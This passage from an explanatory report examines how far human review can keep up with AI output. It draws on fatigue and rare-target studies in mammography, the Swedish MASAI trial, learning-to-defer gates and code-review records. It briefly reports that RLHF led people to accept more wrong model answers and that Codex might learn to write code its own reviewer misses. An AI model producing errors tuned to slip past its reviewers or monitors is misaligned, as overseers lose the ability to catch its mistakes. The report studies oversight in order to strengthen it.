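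The effect of longer hours is harder to judge because most of the controlled evidence comes from other kinds of inspection, especially breast screening, where specialists check X-rays for cancer. The comparison is useful because the specialists are scarce, cancers are rare, and biopsies and later diagnoses show who was right. But a specialist usually needs only about a minute per X-ray and always looks for the same thing, which is very different from checking a proof or a code change.

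### Long sessions

A "vigilance decrement" is a decline in detection as people spend longer on a watching task. In the 1940s, N. H. Mackworth had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after 30 minutes. Many laboratory studies have since found similar declines, and the rules for British cervical screening came to require a break every 10 to 15 minutes.

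The best evidence from a real workplace, by contrast, shows no significant fall in cancer detection as experts read up to 200 mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more. It comes from *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024), which analysed the work of 360 experts who read mammograms from more than a million women in England. The experts also became faster, going from an average of 73.7 seconds per mammogram at the start to 55.1 seconds by the 200th, or from about 49 an hour to 65. Over the same stretch, the share of women they wanted to call back for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms.

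In half of the trial that supplied the data, two experts read each batch in opposite orders. Both became faster and called back fewer women as they went on, so the order of the cases doesn't explain the change. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think the experts remained just as able to recognise cancer but became less willing to call a doubtful image suspicious.

The data are still consistent with a modest decline in detection. The estimated odds of detecting a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998 for every five further mammograms (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 200 mammograms, this compounds to a fall of about 8%, with an interval from a fall of about a fifth to a rise of 3%. Over 100 mammograms, the estimated fall is about 4%, and an earlier study of 148 Norwegian radiologists found a statistically significant fall of 5% over their first 100 cases, so the two results may agree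 better than they first appear to.

The English experts also chose when to rest, so the study doesn't show how they would perform in sessions imposed by a manager. It also doesn't show what happens when reading fills the whole week. The screening programme requires its experts to read at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year, which takes only about 96 hours at the average speed. A smaller study of 22 airport baggage screeners, cited by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, found little sign of a decline at low and medium workloads but did find one at high workloads.

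Reviewing a finished answer or code change is like reading mammograms in that the material stays on the screen until the reviewer decides. Watching an AI agent act in real time, and having to step in before a harmful action takes effect, is closer to Mackworth's clock. The length of each judgement also matters. Most English experts took about two hours to read 200 mammograms, but one of OpenAI's contractors would have written only two or three code critiques in that time.

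Practice can also outweigh fatigue. Jain and colleagues' unaided raters were more accurate in a later round than in the first, though this doesn't show whether their accuracy fell towards the end of each session.

### Rare errors

People miss a higher share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested this at a large academic hospital. Over nine months they slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists. They did it slowly enough that cancers still made up only about 1% of cases, and no radiologist reported noticing. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in a single session, where half the cases were cancers.

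The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic, but only 12% of the same cancers in the session where cancers were common. All six readers in that session found the same seven of the 15 cancers that their department had missed, so those seven were evidently visible. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the session, though the difference was not statistically significant.

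The two settings differed in more than the frequency of cancer, since the radiologists knew that the later session was a test. Evans and colleagues argue that people should, if anything, be more careful when they believe a real patient's health is at stake. The same effect appears in laboratory experiments that vary only the frequency of the target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that miss rates in such experiments have risen from 10% to 30% or 40% as targets became rarer. The usual explanation is that people who rarely find anything spend less time searching and need stronger evidence before they report a target.

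Reviewers miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer, so review becomes less productive as models improve. A team with 2,500 reviewer hours can check 10,000 outputs at fifteen minutes each. For illustration, the table uses Evans and colleagues' two miss rates and assumes that reviewers miss 12% of errors when 10% of outputs are wrong, and 30% when 1% are wrong.

| Outputs produced | Share wrong | Errors caught | Errors that get through | Reviewer hours per error caught |
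|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 880 | 120 | 2.8 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 70 | 30 | 36 |
| 100,000 | 1% | 70 | 930 | 36 |

At the same volume, the better model is still safer, because only 30 errors get through instead of 120. But a tenfold cut in errors has reduced the number that get through only fourfold, and reviewers spend nearly 13 times as many hours on each error they catch. Most of that increase comes from errors being rarer. If reviewers had still missed only 12%, they would have spent 28 hours on each error they caught. The last row covers the case where the better model attracts ten times as much use and the pool of reviewers stays the same.

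The psychological part of this effect may not carry over to AI output. Caruso and colleagues describe several tasks, including spotting road hazards and matching unfamiliar faces, in which it appeared only when people received feedback on their accuracy. Being told often that no target was present seems to teach people not to expect one. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people instead began to count more borderline cases as targets. A code reviewer who seldom learns how approved changes turned out might therefore miss fewer rare errors than a radiologist would, or raise more false alarms.

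Feedback may also help reviewers catch rare errors. In experiments that Caruso and colleagues review, people found more rare targets after a short period in which targets were common and they received feedback. Feedback that exaggerated their misses also made them more willing to report a target. A team could plant known errors among real outputs, as Evans and colleagues did, and tell reviewers which ones they had missed. If one item in twenty were planted, this would take about 5% of the team's hours, but it would also let the team measure its miss rate, which is otherwise hard to learn.

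### Accepting a wrong suggestion

In studies by Jain and colleagues and by Shi and colleagues, raters did worse with a model's help on items the model had misjudged. This is probably due to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong.

Better models make automation bias harder to notice. Suppose a model's suggestions raise reviewers' accuracy from 80% to 90% on items the model gets right and lower it from 37% to 21% on items it gets wrong, which is about the fall that Shi and colleagues found with Claude Sonnet. If the model is right 65% of the time, the two effects nearly cancel and reviewers' overall accuracy rises by only one point. If the model is right 95% of the time, overall accuracy rises from 78% to 87%. The suggestions then appear to help a great deal, but reviewers, who are employed to correct the model's mistakes, correct little more than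 half as many as they would without the suggestions.

Reviewers with a heavier load are probably more tempted to agree with the model, since agreeing is usually the fastest way to finish an item. A team can reduce this risk by having reviewers reach their own verdict before they see the model's. This takes longer, but a large Swedish trial used a partial version of the rule and still saved a great deal of expert labour.

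### The Swedish screening trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) is the strongest test so far of using a model to help a limited number of experts review more cases. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two procedures. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, which is standard practice in European screening. In the other group, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest.

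The radiologists could see the risk score from the start. For medium- and high-risk cases, the system also marked suspicious areas on the image. It hid these marks at first, and the radiologists were told to turn them on only at the end of the reading.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the effect on workload and detection. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added a follow-up count of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years.

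| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI, the radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. They found 5.5 cancers per thousand readings with AI and 2.4 without it. The trial counted readings rather than hours, and a reading with AI may take longer because the radiologist has to consider the AI's marks. But each reading would have to take 79% longer to cancel out the time saved by doing fewer.

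The follow-up supports the narrower conclusion that AI support was no worse on interval cancers. Their rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the result doesn't establish an improvement. The upper end is just inside the 20% margin the researchers had set for showing that AI support was no worse. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but the interval rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other extra cancers might have surfaced later, and some might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade early cancers, the ones most likely to be harmless.

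There is little sign that the radiologists simply followed the system. They were told to call back every woman whose mammogram it rated as extra-high risk, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they called back only 38.9% of these women. This figure covers only high scores, however, and it is harder to detect when a radiologist misses a cancer because the system gave a low score.

The researchers wanted the scores to influence the radiologists to some extent. They reasoned that radiologists would miss fewer cancers in a group of images they knew contained many, and raise fewer false alarms in a group they knew contained very few. Triage uses the effect that Evans and colleagues measured to help radiologists, by concentrating much of the risk in a small group where cancers are less rare.

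The trial is encouraging about triage for AI oversight, but mammography is a poor match in several ways. One is that the correct reading of a mammogram eventually becomes known. Biopsies showed which of the women called back had cancer, and follow-up revealed cancers that screening had missed, so researchers could count the mistakes of both procedures and radiologists could learn from some of their own. In AI oversight, nobody may ever discover that plausible advice was wrong or that an approved code change contains a security flaw. Without such a check, a team that cut its reviews by 44% couldn't tell whether it was missing more errors.

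RLHF also differs from mammography in that training on reviewers' verdicts can make a policy's errors harder to spot, whereas overlooking a tumour doesn't make later tumours harder to see. Wen and colleagues found that people accepted more of a model's wrong answers after RLHF. A triage model could lose accuracy for the same reason if training rewards the policy for outputs that the triage model scores as safe.

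MASAI saved readings by dropping the second reader for some mammograms. Every mammogram still had at least one human reader, so the procedure could never have saved more than about half of the readings. A team that already reviews each output just once would have to leave some outputs without any human review to save time this way, which MASAI did not test. The trial also used a single AI system in one country, and all but two of its 16 readers had read screening images for more than five years.

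### Choosing which cases go to a person

MASAI used a fixed rule to decide how many people should read each image. A system can also learn such a rule from data, an approach called learning to defer. It has three parts: a model $m$ that can answer a case $x$, a person $h$ who can also answer it, and a gate $g(x)$, which is the probability that the model's answer stands. Developers train the system to reduce the expected number of mistakes:

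$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\,g(x)\,\mathbf{1}[m(x)\neq y] \;+\; \big(1-g(x)\big)\,\mathbf{1}[h(x)\neq y]\,\Big]$$

Here $y$ is the right answer, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If the person can review any number of cases, the best gate sends them a case whenever they are more likely than the model to be right. This differs from sending people the cases the model is most likely to get wrong, because people are just as likely to get some of those cases wrong.

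When reviewers are scarce, the system must also choose among the cases where a person would help. Consider three invented outputs.

| Output | Model right | Reviewer right | Gain from review | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 60% | 5 points | 30 minutes |
| B | 70% | 95% | 25 points | 60 minutes |
| C | 85% | 97% | 12 points | 10 minutes |

A gate based only on the model's uncertainty would send A first. The team's best choice can depend on whether the limit is on outputs or hours. If it can review a fixed number of outputs, it should choose B. If it has a fixed number of hours and many outputs of each kind, it should choose those like C, because it can review six of them in the hour B would take, for a total gain of 72 points.

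If fatigue lowers a reviewer's accuracy with every case, sending them an easy case now makes them less reliable on a hard one later. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes FALCON, a system that accounts for this effect when assigning each case to a model or a person. It bases each assignment on the current case and the number of cases the person has already handled. Reinforcement learning trains it to get as many cases right as possible while keeping the person's share between a lower and an upper limit. It might give an easy first case to the model, then two hard ones to the person, and late in the session give even a hard case to the model.

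Zhang and colleagues simulated the fatigue. Their artificial expert improves briefly during a warm-up and then declines along a curve:

$$w(n) = b + \frac{p-b}{1+e^{k(n-c)}}$$

where $w(n)$ is the expert's accuracy after $n$ cases, $p$ is peak accuracy, $b$ is the floor, $c$ is the midpoint of the decline and $k$ sets how steep it is. The researchers drew these values at random from chosen ranges. For one set of everyday images, the middle of each range gives an expert who is right about 90% of the time after a dozen images, 68% after 75, and 45% after 150. The image classifier in the experiment was right 65% of the time, so this expert would become less accurate than the classifier after about 78 images.

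As expected with such experts, a gate that tracks workload does well. FALCON was generally more accurate than four earlier methods, whatever share of cases went to the person. It was still more accurate when the simulated expert's accuracy stayed above 80% throughout, so its advantage doesn't come only from extreme fatigue.

The assumed decline is far steeper than any that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues measured. Zhang and colleagues mention a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, more than three times the usual number, but a single incident can't show that fatigue was the cause. If real reviewers decline as little as the English experts did, a fatigue-aware gate would have little fatigue to correct for, and one designed for a steep decline would send too many late cases to the model. The simulation also assumes that the expert is equally likely to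 err on easy and hard images and that every case takes the same amount of work. Neither assumption is plausible for reviewers of code or proofs.

A team could measure its own reviewers' decline by planting outputs with known answers throughout their sessions, but this would use a lot of the time the team was trying to save. Estimating a reviewer's accuracy of around 80% with a typical error of five percentage points takes 64 verdicts. Measuring it in each of ten successive stretches of a session takes 640 verdicts, or 160 hours per reviewer at fifteen minutes each. If reviewers tire in roughly the same way, the team could pool their results so that each reviewer judges fewer planted outputs.

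## Records from labelling operations and code review

Few organisations plant known errors to measure their reviewers. Most record volume, such as how many labels they bought, how many code changes they merged and how long each change waited. These records come from real work done under deadlines, but many things change at once and nobody checks most verdicts against the truth. In the best-documented case, a software company tripled its volume of code changes with only 50% more reviewers. It kept merging the changes, but people reviewed a smaller share of them and commented on fewer of those they reviewed.

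### Who supplies the labels

Early RLHF needed few people. OpenAI used about 40 contractors to label data for InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, and Anthropic got most of its early comparisons from even fewer people. Developers reveal less about their labellers today. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The published count of comparisons for Llama 2, for example, doesn't show how many people made them.

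Labelling vendors' claims about their own workforces, such as having thousands of experts ready, are unreliable without independent support. According to Lambert, some vendors have named companies as customers without ever working for them, and others delivered the agreed data only after the buyer threatened legal or financial action.

Labelling work seems to be moving towards specialists. Lambert names two main uses of human data today besides preference comparisons: writing training prompts and working on tasks that are still difficult for the best models. The experienced Python programmers in OpenAI's CriticGPT experiment fit this pattern.

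Developers can also get preferences from ordinary users, by showing them two answers or asking for a thumbs up or down. These labels take no paid reviewer time, but users can judge only what they understand. The two answers may also barely differ. Lambert describes ChatGPT offering him a pair so similar that a choice between them would be mostly noise.

### People, money or time

A developer short of labels may lack people, money or time, and each shortage has a different remedy. If a team spends $500,000, the size of Lambert's smaller contract, on expert work at an assumed $100 an hour, it can buy 5,000 hours. A comparison then costs $25 if it takes fifteen minutes and $200 if it takes two hours.

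Contracts of this kind typically run for six weeks, so the vendor would need about 33 experts working 25 hours a week. If it can find only ten qualified experts, they will supply 1,500 hours and cost $150,000. The other $350,000 will buy no more hours in those six weeks unless higher pay attracts more experts or the vendor quietly lowers its standard.

Lambert's account shows signs of all three shortages. Vendors give priority to customers with large budgets or influential brands, so a new team may have to wait even if it can pay. This suggests a shortage of people, or at least of vendors able to organise them. Time matters because buyers have to book the work in advance and often can't postpone it if they realise it would be better to collect the data later, from a newer model.

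Buyers also waste some of the labels they pay for. They spend the first weeks of a contract calibrating instructions, and should expect to discard a larger share of the early batches. Data that doesn't fit the buyer's training system can become outdated before anyone uses it. Lambert thinks it likely that millions of dollars' worth of such data never reaches a final model. If a team discards a third of its labels, eliminating that waste would give it 50% more usable labels, the same gain as hiring 50% more reviewers.

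This is one experienced buyer's description, and it can't establish which shortage is most common. Records of pay and hours delivered would help distinguish them. If higher pay quickly brought in more qualified reviewers, money would be the main limit. A rise in pay without a rise in hours would point instead to a shortage of qualified people.

### A company that tripled its code changes

Code review leaves much better records. Developers usually submit their work as a pull request, a proposed set of changes that colleagues can inspect before it becomes part of the program. The system records who wrote the changes, who approved them, who commented and when.

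*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses code review records from a mid-sized software company, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. The company did not limit spending on AI tools.

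By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. The company marked about 90% of them as written by AI. The total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

The table scales the company's starting volume to 100 pull requests. Its figures are approximate because they combine the reported growth in volume with rounded shares.

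| What happened to the pull requests | Before | April 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 | 3.1 times |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 | 1.7 times |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 | 2.9 times |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 | 9 times |
| An AI system reviewed (overlaps with the rows above) | 19 | 260 | 14 times |

Reviews with a human comment grew only a little faster than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. AI reviewers did most of the extra reviewing, and most of the extra human reviews were approvals without comment.

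A reviewer who approves a change without comment may still have read every line and found nothing to add, or the AI reviewer may already have raised the obvious points. He and colleagues had no record of the time spent on each review. But the median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61. Going by their figures for lines changed per developer, the company was changing roughly 3.6 times as much code as before, or 2.4 times as much per reviewer.

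Three commented reviews a month is hardly a full workload, even if a few people did far more. The reviewers were developers who also wrote code, and their target counted merged pull requests, not careful reviews. Reviewer hours may therefore have been scarce partly because the company rewarded other work, and a company could change that incentive without hiring anyone.

### Faster merging through less review

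Waiting times are consistent with a reviewing bottleneck. He et al. compared AI-written pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-written ones took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging or closing, although they went through no more rounds of revision.

Across the company, the slowest tenth of pull requests took at least 66 hours at the peak in 2025, and delays then shortened. For pull requests that received a human comment, the same measure was 63 hours before the increase, peaked at about 114, and was still about 73 in 2026. The company reduced its overall delay by letting more changes skip careful human review, including through AI review and automatic approval. People may have kept the difficult changes for themselves, which could explain some of the remaining delay.

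We would expect this from Naito's inequality when volume outgrows the pool of reviewers. But the records can't prove that overload caused the cut in human review. Automatic reviewers were improving over the same months, and the company might have adopted them even if it had more than enough human reviewers.

The cause of the extra output is uncertain too. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they began using AI, relative to coworkers whose use hadn't changed in the same months. Their preferred estimate is that AI use at April 2026 levels multiplied output by 1.46, well below the raw 2.09. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. Developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it, so the effect is hard to estimate. Whatever the cause, reviewers had to deal with the extra pull requests.

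### Whether quality held

He et al. describe the merge rate as essentially flat, but according to a footnote it fell from 91% to 85%, so the share of pull requests that did not merge rose from 9% to 15%. At three times the volume, that is about five times as many unmerged pull requests. Reviewers may have rejected more bad work, or developers may have abandoned more experiments. Either way, a high merge rate is weak evidence of quality once approval has become easier to get.

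Reverts, which undo an earlier change, are a better indicator of quality because they happen after merging. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly, which is some evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. However, somebody has to notice a problem before a change is reverted.

Suppose 2% of changes contain a serious defect, and staff find and revert half of those changes soon after merging, so reverts equal 1% of all changes. If the share with defects doubles to 4% and staff, who now read less of the code, find only a quarter of them, reverts still equal 1%. But the share of changes with an undiscovered defect has risen from 1% to 3%. With 3.1 times as many changes, the number with undiscovered defects is more than nine times as high.

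He and colleagues report that AI-written pull requests were less likely to be reverts. This doesn't show that they were less likely to need reverting, because the company's records don't link each revert to the change it undid.

The researchers also found that the number of bug-fix pull requests per developer rose to an estimated 2.6 times its earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests of all kinds. They had no issue-tracker data to show whether developers finally had time for old bugs or were repairing new AI-written code. Some of the rise may come only from AI tools writing clearer titles, which made fixes easier to identify.

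Another test compared what developers did after merging AI-written changes with what they did after merging other changes. A bug fix by the same developer in the same program was 5.3 percentage points more likely within a week of an AI-written change. But a new feature was also 4.8 points more likely, so the developers seem to have been busier in general, and there was no clear sign of extra repair work. The test would miss a defect that surfaced months later or that a colleague fixed.

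He and colleagues conclude that they found no evidence of a sudden drop in quality but can't rule out some loss of quality. The revert rate doesn't support a stronger conclusion. The company could learn more by having qualified engineers closely examine a random sample of 200 merged changes that no person had reviewed. If 5% contained a serious defect, the standard error of the estimate would be about 1.5 percentage points. At an hour per change, the examination would take 200 hours.

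### More code than releases

If human review were limiting software production, AI tools should increase the amount of code written more than the amount released. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found such a gap among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where developers store code and work on it together. AI tools raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by up to 180%, but releases of finished software by only 30%.

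That comparison somewhat overstates the gap. The 180% is the sum of the effects of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, interactive agents that work alongside the developer, and autonomous agents that complete a task alone. The 30% includes only the first two, because the researchers report no effect of autonomous agents on releases. Without those agents, the increase in commits is about 140%.

The table gives the increase in each measure 21 to 30 weeks after a developer adopted a tool.

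| Measure | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests opened | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not reported |

In the table, developers using interactive agents changed 8.4 times as many lines but opened only 1.65 times as many pull requests, so the gain shrank fivefold. From pull requests to releases, it shrank by a further factor of only about 1.4. Formal review starts when someone opens a pull request, so most of the gap between lines and releases arises before formal review begins.

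AI tools may write wordier code, which would inflate the line count. If we start from commits instead, the gain shrinks by a factor of about 1.3 between the commit and the pull request, and by about 1.4 after the pull request. Code review could explain some of the second reduction, but so could testing, or a team releasing once a month regardless of how many changes are ready.

Developers also check an agent's work before they submit it. If that counts as review, human judgement could explain more of the loss. Demirer and colleagues did not measure how long anyone spent reviewing, either before or after the pull request.

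They infer a human bottleneck from a model of production in six stages, running from lines of code through files, commits, pull requests and projects to releases. Each stage combines the output of the previous one with human effort. If $G_{s-1}$ is the factor by which output has grown at one stage, and human effort at the next stage stays fixed, the values that best fit the autocomplete results give

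$$G_s = \big[\,0.75\,G_{s-1}^{-3} + 0.25\,\big]^{-1/3}$$

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. From this, the formula predicts gains of 54% in files (51% measured), 30% in commits (36% measured) and, three stages later, 9% in releases (10% measured). Under the formula, releases would rise by less than 10% even if the number of lines grew without limit. Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, above that limit, presumably because they also help with later stages.

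The model shows how a fixed supply of human effort could produce the gap. But it treats whatever AI doesn't speed up as human effort, so it would fit equally well if the scarce input were testing, design or good ideas. In Eastwood's MIT Sloan article *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer says some bottlenecks are technical and mechanical tasks people have to do because AI isn't good at them.

Demand may also be a limit, and adding reviewers wouldn't remove it. Demirer and colleagues found that more new applications have appeared in several large app marketplaces since mid-2025, but that use of new applications in their first three months has not increased.

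The researchers made these estimates from observational data, matching each adopter with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. When they applied the same method to Docker, a tool without AI, they found a 23% increase in commits, so some of the measured gain may reflect people adopting tools when they are about to be busy. The release result also depends heavily on one product. Adopters of Claude Code made 29% more releases, while the estimates for the other two interactive agents were close to zero.

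The two studies suggest different answers about review. In the public projects that Demirer and colleagues studied, much of the gain disappeared before colleagues could begin reviewing. At the company, where every engineer had a target for merged changes, the extra work was merged, but the amount of human review fell.

### OpenAI's model reviewer

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025), a talk published in November 2025, reported that a model reviewed every pull request in OpenAI's internal repositories. Reviewers with access to the whole repository did better than those that saw only the changed lines.

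The developers can adjust how much the reviewer reports. When they asked GPT-5 for every possible issue, it found more real ones but also raised many false alarms. Asking only for serious bugs had the opposite effect. Trębacz's rule is that the harm a comment prevents should outweigh the time it takes to check and the damage it may do if it's wrong.

Whether a code review comment is worth showing depends heavily on how long developers take to check it. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a correct comment saves two hours of later repairs and a wrong one causes twenty minutes of needless work. If checking takes ten minutes, the comment is worth showing when it has more than about a 21% chance of being right. If checking takes an hour, the chance must be above about 57%.

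Some comments can take an hour to check. Trębacz said she had several times dismissed a comment on her own code as wrong, then discovered after an hour's investigation that the model was right. OpenAI had also hired very experienced software engineers to assess the comments, but they found it hard to judge code they hadn't written and didn't maintain. The work therefore depends partly on knowing a particular program, and a company can't quickly gain that knowledge by hiring more good programmers.

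To judge how useful the reviewer is in practice, OpenAI tracks developers' reactions to its comments, how often a comment leads to a code change, and how many reported issues go unfixed. According to a summary of the talk, over 80% of reactions are positive. These measures show that developers find the comments helpful, though OpenAI is reporting on its own product.

Code review records don't show how many bugs the reviewer misses. If neither the model nor a person notices a bug, there is no comment to rate and no reported issue to fix or ignore. Reactions to comments can also be wrong, as Trębacz's own early dismissals show. She warned against relying too much on what is easy to measure rather than what would matter in the worst case.

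She also said that people had begun to rely on the reviewer and might assume that its approval meant the code was safe to deploy, which is a form of automation bias. OpenAI monitors this through the number of reported issues that remain unfixed, which she said was not a prominent problem so far. But that number measures whether developers ignore the reviewer's warnings, so it would not detect a developer who trusts the reviewer too much, fixing every issue it reports without looking for the ones it missed.

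Shared error is another risk because the same model, Codex, both writes and reviews code. Trębacz noted that it might learn to write code in ways that its own reviewer doesn't catch. OpenAI plans to use developers' responses as training signals, which could increase or reduce this risk. Each time a developer accepts or rejects a comment during normal work, the company gets a label almost free. That label contains independent human judgement if the developer checked the comment, but if the developer simply accepted it, training on the label reinforces the model's own judgement.

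### How many deployed agents still depend on people

In programming, unlike most fields, compilers and tests can do some of the checking. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who build AI agents in other fields and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. They focused on 86 survey responses about agents in regular or pilot use.

Builders reported that 74% of the agents depended on human evaluation, 52% on a model judge and 42% on fixed rules. They could choose several answers, and 39% used both people and a model judge. Only 31 people answered the question, so 74% means 23 agents, and sampling error alone gives a range of about 59% to 90%. Builders were naming every method they used, so their answers can't support the claim in the study's summary that people were the *main* check.

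Of the 60 agents whose builders answered, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Fifteen of the 20 teams interviewed had no benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with known answers) for testing their agents. In some fields the right answer emerges slowly. For example, a team whose agent handles insurance approvals for clinicians learns of a mistake only when it leads to a financial loss or a delay for a patient.

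All the interviewed teams that used a model judge combined it with human review. Pan and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the judge rates its confidence in each response, and experts check the doubtful ones and a random sample of the confident ones. Sending doubtful responses to experts resembles the method that worked for Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind. The random sample is just as important, because without it a team wouldn't find out when its judge was confidently wrong.

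These results are about a year old, and Pan and colleagues warn against treating them as fixed rates. They recruited partly through their own professional networks and studied agents that had reached users, so teams that failed for lack of reviewers would be missing from the sample. They also counted checks by end users as human evaluation, even when the user may not be qualified to spot a subtle error.

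The percentages also don't measure how much human time each agent needs. A team whose experts approve every output and a team whose experts check one in a thousand would both count as depending on people. If their volume grew, the first team would need more reviewers almost immediately, while the second could handle many times more outputs without hiring anyone.
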